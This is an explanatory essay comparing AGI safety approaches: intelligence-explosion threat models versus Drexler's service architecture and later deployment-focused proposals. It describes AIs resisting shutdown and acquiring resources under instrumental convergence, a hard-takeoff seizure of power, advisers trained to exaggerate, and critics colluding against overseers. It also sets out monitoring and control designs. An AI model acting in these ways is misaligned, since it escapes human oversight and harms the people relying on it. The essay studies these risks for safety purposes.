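# Should AGI Safety Work Focus on Agent Architecture and Deployment or on an Intelligence Explosion?

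## What is an intelligence explosion, and why did safety research start from it?

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, compressing years of progress into months or less. Much early work on the catastrophic risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) started from this possibility. AGI means an AI system that equals or exceeds human intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Researchers usually pictured one machine that rewrites itself, soon surpasses the people in charge of it, and reshapes the world to suit whatever goal it has. Other researchers think the danger lies in how developers put AI systems together and what people then let those systems do.

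### I. J. Good's argument

The classic statement of the idea comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any human could. The new machine would be a better designer still, and the process would repeat. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

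Good made that last claim on a condition that later writers tend to leave out. The machine had to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reprints the passage in full. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, quotes a 1959 version in which Good wanted machines to have "the aim of serving human beings". It also quotes a 1970 paper in which Good argued that a power switch might not be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators, recommend good pay for them, and later replace them with robots. Good still wanted an ultraintelligent machine built, and the 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

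The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the argument as premises and a conclusion, so that critics could see which claims to dispute. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that if there is AI there will soon be AI+, and that if there is AI+ there will soon be AI++. He concludes that there will be AI++. He qualifies each step with "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, deliberate prevention and lack of interest. The argument also assumes that systems can be compared on a scale of intelligence, and Chalmers grants that one might doubt such a scale exists.

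The argument depends mostly on its last step. A machine that can improve on its designers need not start an explosion, because the improvements may shrink. Suppose the first machine produces a successor 10% better than itself, the second manages 5%, the third 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is better than the one before, but the sequence levels off about 21% above the first. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, therefore treated the question as one about returns, meaning how much ability an AI gains when it invests its abilities in improving AI. Yudkowsky borrows the number k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium produces. With k below 1, the reaction dies away. The counterpart in AI is an "intelligence fizzle", in which each further gain requires exponentially more computing power. With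 k a little above 1, AI raises the growth rate gradually, while an explosion needs k well above 1.

Scholars still dispute whether an intelligence explosion is plausible. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the idea rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, collect objections from Toby Walsh, including that a dog would lose at chess to a decent human player however fast it thought. They consider his objections far from conclusive.

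### From a growth argument to a threat model

Good's argument leaves open what goal the machine has and whether there is one such machine or many. Turning the argument into a threat model, an account of how a catastrophe would happen, requires further assumptions.

One assumption is that the loop runs inside a single system. In the scenario that Yudkowsky calls a hard takeoff, the first AI whose self-improvements keep leading to further improvements rewrites its software, or buys or steals far more hardware, without waiting for anyone to build a new chip factory. It then solves protein design, orders custom molecules from commercial laboratories by email, and uses them to start its own manufacturing. Under this assumption, the speed-up gives one party an advantage over everyone else, and safety researchers have a single system to get right. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed, and he and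 Yudkowsky debated the matter online in late 2008. Yudkowsky later summarized the rival view roughly as the claim that no single AI matters much compared with an economy of seven billion people, so AI progress will for some time depend more on the whole world's contributions than on any one system's work on itself.

To be dangerous, the machine must also have a reason to do harm. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) offers one in two theses about agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out a series of actions in pursuit of a goal. The orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be, so a very intelligent machine won't necessarily care about people. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with many different final goals would pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and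 acquiring resources. For example, an AI whose only goal is to calculate decimals of pi would have a reason to acquire more computers, and people would be both a possible threat to its work and a source of raw material.

The harm comes from the goal having no stopping point, and adding one is harder than it looks. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. It could make them and then keep checking the count forever, acquiring resources for each new check, as long as checking had no downside and no other action served its goal better.

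Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues argued in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010) that the first AI with humanlike research ability might reach superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond any human's, too quickly for researchers and policymakers to develop adequate safety measures first. They were writing for the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of their reasons was that if the software for general intelligence arrives late, cheap computers will already be plentiful, and whoever has the software can immediately run many fast copies. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) calls this computing overhang.

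The last assumption is a decisive lead, which removes any outside check. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) named the end state a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which brought these ideas together, called the route there a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for complete world domination.

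In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the book led by KatjaGrace (2014), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times more productive would still account for only a modest fraction of world output. Christiano thought one project could gain a decisive lead if there were a sudden change in which resources are valuable. If AI research capacity abruptly became the most valuable thing in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might find itself with 90%. The same change would not matter much if it came slowly, so a decisive lead depends heavily on the change being fast and unexpected.

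The goal assumption also depends on specific conditions. Bostrom argues that an agent has strong reason to make itself more intelligent if its goals are fairly unbounded and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence. He does not claim this of every agent, since one with access to reliable expert advice may have little need to improve its own intelligence. Without either condition, the argument for relentless self-improvement is much weaker.

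### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. A fast takeoff takes months or less and a slow one takes years, though usage varies. Bostrom's book used "fast" for minutes to days, "slow" for decades or centuries, and "moderate" for anything in between, so a three-year takeoff would be moderate in his terms. Christiano has proposed an economic test instead, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

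In the book's model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort going into improving the system ("optimization power") divided by how hard the system is to improve ("recalcitrance"). At first, people supply most of the effort. After a point Bostrom calls crossover, the AI supplies most of it, so the effort grows with the AI's own ability. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows by a constant amount each year. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling takes less time than the last. Bostrom expected it to fall and judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely, but did not rule out a slow one.

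The length of each cycle matters as much as the return on it. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942. With k at 1.0006, the neutron level doubled every two minutes, and Fermi shut the pile down after twenty-eight minutes, or about fourteen doublings. The level rose this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons are released after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same k on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and fourteen doublings would have taken less than a second and a half. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, but the arithmetic helps show why people who expected a fast takeoff doubted that stepping in would work once it had begun.

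*Superintelligence FAQ* describes a slow takeoff in which AI takes fifty years to go from average human level to outclassing everyone, leaving people time to test and retest the machines' programming and build institutions. The FAQ says there would be little point in planning now for such a takeoff, because people nearer the time will have far more resources to plan with. Much of the case for early safety work therefore depended on takeoff being faster than this.

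### Capability, autonomy and speed

Capability, autonomy and speed of growth are separate properties, though the classic model links them so closely that they can look like one. A system that translated any text into any language better than the best human translators would be extremely capable within its field. It would have no autonomy (the extent to which a deployed system acts without human approval of each step) if it only returned translations and never sent messages, spent money or started tasks. Its developer might be able to produce a much better version next month or only in ten years, and the current system's capability and autonomy would be the same either way.

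If someone gives the same translation system an email account and tells it to negotiate a contract, its autonomy increases while its capability stays the same, and it can fail in ways it couldn't when it only translated. Conversely, a crude trading program with authority to place orders may have a great deal of autonomy and very little ability, and may lose its owner a fortune.

Some standard definitions of intelligence make the distinction hard to maintain. Everitt and colleagues define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". By that measure, the translator barely counts as intelligent, and any gain in intelligence is by definition a gain in some agent's ability to achieve its goals. Their review also describes a contrary view from the engineer Eric Drexler, that an increasingly automated research process could become superhumanly intelligent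 without containing an agent.

Drexler's possibility matters for Good's argument, which requires machines to do design work but not to act unsupervised. People could in principle read and approve every design, though they might not continue to do so as the pace increased. Recursive self-improvement should therefore be defined broadly, as AI systems doing the work that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that work better. No single system has to rewrite itself, so an explosion of this kind could happen in a laboratory that uses only narrow tools.

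### Why the threat model sets the priorities

Safety priorities are how people divide money, researchers, tests and rules among possible causes of catastrophe. The choice of threat model affects these priorities mostly through how many attempts people expect to get at making a technology safe. Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures. When a footbridge sways, for example, they find out why and add dampers to the next one. This works when failures are small enough to survive and far enough apart to learn from.

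In the classic model, if the first system to cross the threshold also wins a decisive lead, nobody gets a chance to correct a second one. Safety work therefore has to be done beforehand, and it has to focus on the machine's goals because outside controls will not hold. Yudkowsky and colleagues made "Friendly AI" their main approach, meaning AI with benevolent motivations that stay stable while it improves itself. Such a machine might make a million successive changes to its own code, and none of them could be allowed to have a catastrophic effect. They thought stability was achievable because an agent has reason to refuse changes to what it values, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people. This is why the institute favoured decision theory and idealized models of self-modifying programs at a time when, by its own account, nobody knew how to build an AI with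 human-level intelligence.

Trouble could instead arrive as a series of separate failures. One company's agent might delete its customer records, another might leak private files, and several trading agents might drive each other into losses. People could investigate each case, withdraw the system and give the next one narrower permissions. The useful work would then be testing systems in the settings where people will use them, logging what they do and keeping a way to undo it. A theory of how a system can keep its goals stable while modifying itself would be less useful.

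More recent accounts of an explosion do not fit either pattern neatly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from the premise that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, forcing a rapid succession of hard-to-reverse decisions on matters from new weapons to AI-enabled autocracy. This could go badly even if no single machine seizes power. There is already some evidence of acceleration. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), a sceptical essay, reports an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two.

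Should safety work focus on how developers build AI agents, what they let those agents do and where they deploy them, or on preparing for a period in which AI research accelerates itself? If both deserve some effort, how should people divide it?

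## What did Eric Drexler propose to study instead of a self-improving agent?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) asked safety researchers to study how people produce AI systems and which tasks they assign to those systems, rather than assume that very advanced AI must be a self-improving agent. He wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom also worked. His alternative is comprehensive AI services, a model of general intelligence as a collection of task-focused services, including services that build new ones.

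A service, in this sense, is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Examples include translating a document and searching for a better neural network design. People usually call an AI system general if it alone can learn to do almost anything. In Drexler's model, the whole collection of services is general because it can provide new ones as needed. In a conference talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) explained that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI. He avoided the usual term because people hear it as "AGI agent".

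Drexler's model still includes agents. A self-driving car, for example, is an agent because it plans and acts, and Drexler expects people to want many such systems. But he treats them as products of AI research and sees no need for an agent to run the research.

Part of Drexler's case is that the picture of AI as an agent began as an idealized model of human decision makers and carries over assumptions that suit organisms better than software. These assumptions are that an intelligent system exists as a continuous individual, learns from its own experience, improves by changing itself and has aims in the wider world. An animal needs all of these traits, but a translation program can run only while it translates a sentence, and its developers can train its replacement on text it never processed.

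### Recursive improvement across a research system

The argument for recursive improvement rests on the assumption that AI will advance until it can speed up or take over any task that people do. It could then do the same for the tasks people still do in AI research, including building better research tools. The argument doesn't depend on which tasks are automated first, how quickly this happens or what technology the tools use.

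AI research can be divided among specialized tools because it consists of many loosely connected jobs, such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network designs, designing chips and testing the results. None of these jobs needs a system that can do everything. Suppose a tool for devising training algorithms finds a better one. Engineers use it to retrain the tool that searches for network designs, which then finds a better design for the algorithm tool. Both tools have improved without rewriting themselves, because the laboratory used each tool's output to improve the other.

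By 2017, Drexler could point to systems that used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, to discover network designs and training procedures better than existing ones. People still had to define the range of candidates for these systems to search, and Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. These examples show that machines can take over individual research tasks, but they are much weaker evidence that machines can take over all of them.

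Partial automation can still speed up research greatly. If a project takes 100 days of sequential work and tools reduce 80 of those days to almost nothing, the project takes about 20 days and research runs five times as fast. If tools do the same for 95 of the days, the project takes about five days and research runs twenty times as fast. Automating the additional 15 days quadruples the speed because the remaining human work determines how long the project takes. This is one reason to watch the automation of AI research long before it is complete, and Drexler recommends it as a leading indicator of acceleration.

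Drexler argues against putting the whole research process inside one agent, partly because of timing. In the classic takeover story, the machine becomes good at improving AI before it becomes good at planning a seizure of power. At that earlier point, its developers already have a powerful tool for AI development and can use it to speed up their ordinary research. He also argues that enclosing the research process in an agent does not make it simpler. A self-improving agent would need to do everything the research tools do, and its builders would also have to integrate these functions tightly and make the result autonomous.

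This is a good argument that the services route exists, but a weaker one that developers will take it. Critics such as the researcher Richard Ngo have doubted that they will, and Drexler later conceded that language models may make general agents easier to develop than people had thought.

### The explosion is still possible

The report's first chapter is titled "R&D automation provides the most direct path to an intelligence explosion", though readers often take the report for a case against one. Drexler thought the usual assumption, that an explosion requires an agent that can rewrite itself, had encouraged "skepticism and complacency". Someone who finds such an agent far-fetched may conclude that rapid acceleration is far-fetched too, but that doesn't follow if ordinary research tools are enough to cause it.

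The services in Drexler's model improve themselves as a collection, though no single service has to improve itself. Drexler describes the thorough automation of AI research as the natural continuation of what laboratories were already doing. Even careful readers have missed this. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, a long and mostly sympathetic account from 2019, Scott Alexander wrote that superintelligent services "would not self-improve" and that automating every part of AI research would be "a weird idiosyncratic project" that nobody would choose first.

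Under this model, Drexler also expected conventional risks, such as system failures, criminal misuse and economic disruption, to arrive sooner than people thought and perhaps in more acute forms. He considered extreme risks relatively avoidable, but warned that they too could arise more quickly than expected.

Drexler accepted that his model still allows one organisation to gain a decisive strategic advantage. If its private tools speed up its research, and those tools then produce better tools, its rivals may fall far behind, which could concentrate the strongest capabilities in that group. The people who control the tools would hold the advantage, at least at first. Drexler worried more about how people would choose to use advanced AI than about what the AI would choose to do.

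### Development, learning and goals

The safety case for services depends on separating several things that the classic agent combines, including developing a system and using it. A translation service doesn't need to contain the tools for building translation systems. Its developers can use far more data and computing power to train it than any single translation would justify, and they can test the finished product before anyone relies on it.

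Drexler's main example is the self-driving car. Suppose a dangerous road situation comes up once every million miles. A car that drives 10,000 miles a year would encounter it about once a century, so it could hardly learn from it. A fleet of 100,000 cars would encounter it about 1,000 times a year. The manufacturer can pool those cases, retrain the software, test the new version and send it to every car. The cars improve without any car changing its own software, and people can check each change before it reaches the road.

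Drexler also separates learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for being able to solve hard problems. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine concerns only what the machine can do, though it is easy to imagine the machine constantly learning too. Drexler's example is an expert who can no longer form long-term memories but could still solve a difficult engineering problem. Software can work the same way, since developers can train a system and then release a version that never changes.

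This matters for control because a test is informative only about the system tested. A fixed release is the same system that developers tested, but if the system keeps learning after release, or keeps notes from one job to the next, its behaviour may drift from the test results. Drexler's reassurance therefore applies to a particular way of deploying AI, which developers can abandon without making the underlying model more capable.

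Finally, Drexler separates bounded tasks, which have fixed limits on scope, resources and time, from open-ended goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Drexler draws the reassuring conclusion that a very intelligent system can have a very limited task. For example, a system that translates one paragraph has finished when it returns the translation. Acquiring more computers or protecting itself from shutdown next year would not help it translate that paragraph.

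A task can be narrow without having limits of this kind. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who chaired his doctoral committee, pointing out that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning all available resources into chess-playing machinery. Another example is Bostrom's AI that keeps checking its 32 paperclips. A deadline and a penalty for using resources remove the reason to continue, because further checking then makes the result worse.

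This is also why Drexler thinks stronger optimization can make a system safer. Optimizing for one task can remove the ability to do others. A racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, because its designers removed everything that didn't make it faster. If developers penalize an AI system for side effects and for the computation it uses, then planning that doesn't help with the task lowers its score. Drexler therefore expects well-optimized components to have no spare capacity for unrelated plans such as world domination.

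The argument concerns what a task rewards, but training may not produce a system that fits the task exactly. Drexler acknowledges that powerful agents can emerge without anyone designing them, as they did in evolution. People may also deliberately build systems with open-ended goals, and nothing about the services model prevents this. He gives the example of a system with full internet access that is told to maximize the money flowing into certain accounts. It might bet against a company's shares, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to push the price down.

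### One engineering job, done two ways

Drexler applies these separations to engineering design. This is a hard case because a useful design system must understand the world, make plans and talk to people, and those abilities also make a superintelligent agent dangerous. For example, a bus company might want a new battery pack that lasts a full day of driving, fits under the floor, stays within a price limit and doesn't catch fire in a crash.

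The company could give the whole job to one autonomous agent, with a budget, an email account and access to suppliers. Or it could use separate services that propose designs, criticise them, test them and report to an engineer.

| Step | One autonomous agent | Separate services | What the engineer can inspect or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set requirements | Works out what the company wants and begins | An interface service turns a conversation into a written specification | The specification, before any design work starts |
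| Propose | Searches for designs by whatever methods it chooses | Several services each return designs by a deadline | Every proposed design, and each service's data, tools and computing time |
| Criticise | Reviews its own work | Separate critics look for fire risks, hidden costs and legal problems | Every objection, and what each critic knows about the proposers |
| Test | Chooses the tests and summarizes the results | A testing service runs simulations that the engineer has approved | The test conditions and the raw results |
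| Report | Recommends a design and argues for it | A reporting service describes several designs with their costs and risks | The trade-offs, with the option of rejecting every design |
| Build and improve | Orders parts and may modify itself | A purchasing service places approved orders, and a development service later builds an improved version | Each order, and the new version before it replaces the old one |

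The engineer could put some of the same limits on the single agent, for example by capping its budget or demanding to see its drafts. But the agent decides what counts as a draft and what to include in it. Separate services have to send the specification, the designs and the objections to one another, so the company can record them.

None of this requires anyone to understand the neural network inside each service. Drexler assumes that these networks will stay hard to interpret and controls what passes between them. A component can't pass on information it never had. For instance, if the company never tells the fire-safety critic which service proposed a design, the critic has a harder time favouring one proposer.

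The reporting step needs especially careful design, because a system that can't act on its own may still influence what happens by persuading people. Suppose a battery design would be worth 10 to the company if built and nothing if rejected. An honest report gives it a 60% chance of acceptance, so its expected value is 6. An exaggerated report might raise the chance to 90% and the expected value to 9. If developers train the reporting service to maximize actual results, they reward it for exaggerating.

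Drexler's solution is to score advice by how well things would go if the client accepted it. The design then scores 10 whether the chance of acceptance is 60% or 90%, so the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating. This works only if developers score advice this way, and he warns that competition may discourage them from doing so. If companies buy whichever adviser they find most appealing, the market will select for persuasive advice whatever the developers intended.

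The criticism step depends on critics making different mistakes. If five critics each have a one-in-five chance of missing a fire risk, and their errors are independent, all five will miss it only about once in 3,000 cases. If the five are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they will all miss it one time in five.

A more worrying possibility is that the critics notice the risk and conceal it. Some safety researchers have argued that very intelligent systems would recognize a shared interest and work together against the people overseeing them. Drexler thinks developers can prevent this by using many systems with different training and opposing objectives, giving each only the information it needs, and erasing its memory between jobs. A single critic that reports the problem is then enough to expose the collusion. This argument is based on incentives and has not been tested by experiment.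 It works best when the critics differ from one another, which may not be the case if a company buys all of its services from one supplier.

Dividing the job up also creates a new problem, because services that each do their own task correctly may together behave in a way nobody planned. Drexler expects such interactions to be routine and thinks developers will learn from them which arrangements to avoid. He considers managing them easier than controlling a self-modifying superintelligent agent, which seems right as long as the early failures are small.

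### What safety researchers would work on

Drexler wanted researchers to keep studying dangerous agents. Looking back after the release of GPT-4, he described his reframing as "additive rather than subtractive" and said that he took the importance of concerns about agents for granted. But he objected that the agent picture had received too much weight and had skewed the balance of research.

One line of work would identify which combinations of architecture, task and selection pressure become dangerous. Architecture means how a system is built, including its models, memory, tools, goals and permissions. The battery services might be safe with fixed software and separate jobs, but less safe if they shared a permanent memory, and even less safe if the company also kept whichever version brought in the most money. Selecting for revenue could favour strategic behaviour in systems that nobody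 designed as agents. Drexler wanted theorists who study agents to help identify the limits of safe designs, and engineers to work out how to build systems that stay well within those limits. He also wanted researchers to study what would tempt developers to break safety guidelines.

He gave special attention to models that predict human approval. Developers could train these on news, history, fiction, law and advice columns, which contain a huge record of what people do and what others object to. Members of the public could then try to fool the model with difficult cases, and developers could train it further on its mistakes. For the battery pack, such a model might warn that people would object to a cheap material because of the conditions in which it is mined. When the model predicts that people will care about something but can't predict whether they will approve, the design system can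 stop and ask.

An approval model evaluates only the consequences that somebody has predicted. If no one foresees that the battery will leak in cold weather, the model can't take the leak into account. It would therefore be more useful for rejecting obviously unacceptable plans than for catching engineering mistakes. Drexler also thought that approval might be fairly simple to model for self-driving cars but intractable for tasks with broad effects on society, where people disagree about what they want.

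Drexler's most ambitious proposal is to develop AI security services that could contain a hostile superintelligence. Researchers would first simulate contests between attackers and defenders under conditions that favour the attackers. Governments or other institutions would then put strong defences in place before anyone built a dangerous agent, watch for threatening physical capabilities, and intervene when they found them. Drexler argues that a superintelligent agent could dominate the world only if its abilities far exceeded everyone else's, which they would not if the defenders had AI of similar quality and much greater resources.

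This depends heavily on the defenders being ready before the attacker arrives. By then they need to have advanced services and to have agreed on who runs the defences and how much surveillance people will accept. Drexler says little about how they would reach such an agreement and admits that his sketch raises more questions than it can explore, so it is better read as a research topic than as a plan.

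### Description and recommendation

Drexler says that the services model both describes how AI is developed and recommends how it should be. The description was fairly uncontroversial in 2019. AI advanced through research and development, laboratories were automating parts of that work, and most AI products did specific jobs, such as translating text or recognizing faces.

Drexler also expected this pattern to continue up to superintelligent services, which he wrote "will (or readily could)" come before superintelligent agents. The argument from separable research tasks supports "readily could", which is a claim about engineering. Whether these services will come first also depends on what companies and governments choose to do, which is affected by cost, convenience and competition.

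Drexler recommended that developers deliberately keep to this pattern by building systems from distinct parts, giving each part a bounded task, testing products before release and keeping development separate from use. He proposed starting with guidelines that record existing good practice, because developers would have little reason to resist them. He also argued that human oversight need not slow basic research.

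Someone can accept Drexler's recommendation even if they reject his forecast. If general agents turn out to be cheaper or more useful than collections of services, there may be even more reason to separate functions and limit tasks, but developers will have to give up some savings or usefulness to do it. Guidelines that only describe what companies already do would no longer be enough. Drexler himself thought somebody would probably build a general, self-directed agent "unless actively prevented".

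## How do later proposals tie risk to autonomy, networks and deployment?

Drexler published his report before companies began selling language models as general-purpose agents, with tools, memory and permission to act. Later writers had to treat such agents as products already in use. They share his interest in how people build and use AI, but disagree about where the danger lies and whether to expect an intelligence explosion.

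### Autonomy belongs to the whole deployment

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers add a controller, a program that carries out the actions the model proposes and returns the results to it. They may also add a memory, tools such as a web browser, and credentials such as passwords, which determine what the agent can do with those tools.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines how AI might contribute to a permanent catastrophe and which safeguards would have to fail first. They conclude that autonomy is "an engineering and deployment property" that nobody can infer from the model alone. They therefore recommend assessing the complete system, including the model, controller, memory, tools, credentials and surroundings.

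Suppose a company uses the same model for two jobs. In the first, the model answers questions about unpaid invoices. It can read the database but not change it, and a clerk sees every answer. In the second, it pays the invoices itself, keeps notes from one day to the next and works through the night. The model's benchmark scores would be the same in both jobs, but only the second system can send money to a fraudster while no one is watching. The company could remove that risk by changing the payment system's password. Some risk would remain even in the first job, because a clerk who trusts the model may pay a false invoice on its advice.

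Sienicki and Sienicki name five properties that affect what an AI system could do in the world: capability (C), autonomy (A), access to the outside world (X), persistence over time (P), and strategic competence (S), or skill at anticipating and adapting to what others do. They write the system's potential to cause serious effects as g(C, A, X, P, S) and deliberately leave g unspecified. Multiplying the five would be a mistake because the result would be zero if any one of them were zero, yet a system that stops running immediately after a single action can still do lasting damage.

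This formula has no scales or weights, so nobody can use it to rank two deployments, and the paper reports no experiments that compare them. It works better as a checklist. The checklist covers only systems that act largely on their own, though the paper also describes people misusing systems with very little autonomy, and institutions gradually handing over decisions until they can no longer take them back.

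### Keeping dangerous properties apart

If the danger comes from a combination of properties, governments could forbid AI systems that have all of them and allow systems that have only some. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes this for autonomy, generality and intelligence in *Engineering the future* (2025), a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*.

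Aguirre considers systems with only one of the three properties the least worrying. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, is highly capable at one game. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and he thinks they will take a lot of work to manage. He would keep the "Gate" closed to systems that have all three to a high degree, which include full AGI and superintelligence. He calls the permitted systems Tool AI. They can still hurt people, as a chainsaw can, but he doesn't regard them as inherently unsafe the way a pet tiger is.

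People using these tools would make the important decisions. Where a tool does act on its own, Aguirre wants its developer to state the probability that it will exceed its limits and justify that number, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. One way to justify it is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, for example that a person can always shut it down. When he wrote, researchers could do this for short programs and simple properties, and he hoped AI would help them prove much more.

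Aguirre would also allow developers to combine tools into a larger system that is both general and highly capable, as long as no component comes close to AGI and people can follow what passes between the components. This resembles Drexler's comprehensive AI services. Allowing such combinations also makes the rule harder to enforce. If autonomy depends on the whole deployment, a company could connect several permitted tools into a system that is autonomous as well as general and highly capable. A regulator who inspected each tool separately would miss this.

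Aguirre wrote in 2025 that such tools are probably manageable if they stay about as powerful as the best systems of the time. Developers have since gone well beyond that level. He accepts that keeping the Gate closed would delay cures for diseases, but argues that people can still build AGI later if they wait, while they may not be able to undo a mistake.

### A predictor without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, also identify three properties that are dangerous together, but theirs are intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. They leave out generality because they think a system with no goals of its own can safely know about almost everything. They argue that an AI needs all three properties to escape human control, so removing one should prevent most such cases. For extra safety, they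 try both to remove goal-directedness and to severely limit affordances.

Goal-directedness here means preferring one outcome to another. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, while a program that only estimates how likely a photograph is to show a cat is not. Today's language models acquire goals when developers train them to follow instructions and please users, and a model that imitates human writing may also imitate the writers' goals.

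Their alternative, which they call Scientist AI, has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Each theory T receives a weight that depends on how well it predicts the data D and how briefly one can state it:

weight of T ∝ P(D given T) × 2^(−length of T in bits)

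The probability of an answer is then the average of all the theories' predictions, with better theories counting for more. There are too many theories to go through one by one, so a neural network would approximate the average.

Averaging matters most when the system checks another AI's actions. Suppose an agent in a chemical plant proposes to open a valve, and two theories explain the sensor readings equally well. The chance of an accident is 1% under the first theory and 41% under the second. If the theories are equally simple, the average is 21%. If the second takes three more bits to state, it gets one-eighth of the first one's weight, and the average falls to about 5.4%. If the plant's limit is 5%, the valve stays closed in both cases. A system that used only the first theory would report 1% and allow the action.

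Bengio and colleagues would treat unclear safety rules similarly, blocking an action that would probably break the rules on any plausible reading. They think nobody can write down every unacceptable action in advance. This is also a problem for Aguirre's mathematical guarantees, because proving that a program obeys its rules doesn't show that the rules are adequate.

Several features are meant to prevent the system from developing goals. It would keep no memory between questions, and its training would not reward it for real-world outcomes. Users could also ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer, because a forecast can influence the event it predicts. For example, a published election forecast may change how people vote, and a system that could choose among several self-fulfilling forecasts would have some power over the result.

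A user could still turn the Scientist AI into an agent with a simple program that queries it about what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carries out the answer, and includes the result in the next query. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and propose that a second copy of the system should screen questions and answers, with laws and security measures as further protection. So a design without goals makes an accidental agent less likely, but whether the system remains a non-agent depends on who has access to it and what they connect it to.

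The Scientist AI was published as a research plan to adapt existing language models as guardrails in the short term and train a new system from scratch in the longer term. Researchers had tried the key methods only on short theories in particular fields, using networks much smaller than the leading models. The guardrail must also be at least as capable as the AI it checks, so its developers would have to keep up with the companies that build agents.

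### General ability from a network of agents

Aguirre and Bengio focus mostly on what developers should put into a system. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argue that general intelligence might appear in a network of agents that nobody designed as a single system. They call this "patchwork AGI". No agent in the network could do everything a person can, but together they might.

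Their example is a financial report. One agent plans the work and asks a second to find company filings. A third extracts the revenue figures, a fourth writes code to analyse the trends, and the first combines the results. The group can produce a report that none of its members could produce alone. They expect networks like this to grow because the most capable models cost too much for most jobs, so customers will prefer cheaper specialists. Shared communication standards also make the specialists easier to connect.

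Drexler found it reassuring that a collection of specialists could do the work of a general agent. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues cite him as a forerunner but warn that a patchwork of specialists might become generally intelligent without anyone noticing, whereas developers can test a single AGI before releasing it. They propose a controlled market in which agents trade services. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper by Tomašev and others, classifies such markets by whether people design them or they arise spontaneously, and by how easily activity crosses into the human economy. Without intervention, a market would probably arise spontaneously and be open to the human economy. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes a designed market with guarded links to the human economy and four layers of defence.

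The first layer is the market's own rules. Agents reach outside data only through approved channels, and people check actions with serious real-world effects. Every agent has an identity that cannot be forged, a legal owner and a permanent record of what it did. Before taking on a risky job, an agent puts down a deposit, which it loses if an independent overseer finds that it behaved maliciously or negligently. Fees discourage behaviour that harms others. For instance, an agent that fills a shared database with material that is 95% redundant would pay a high fee, because the extra material makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone else.

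These rules include controls against what the paper calls "runaway intelligence". Some are always in place, such as barriers that prevent direct contact between agents that run code and agents that hold data. Others take effect when monitors detect a warning sign, such as one agent creating many new ones, a group taking most of the computing power, or a sudden jump in test scores. The market can then isolate the agents and limit their resources. In an emergency, operators could disable tools for self-modification or slow down all communication.

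The second layer sets minimum standards for individual agents. For example, each agent must resist manipulation by other agents, and its overseers must be able to stop it. They must also be able to stop any work it has passed on to others, which would otherwise continue.

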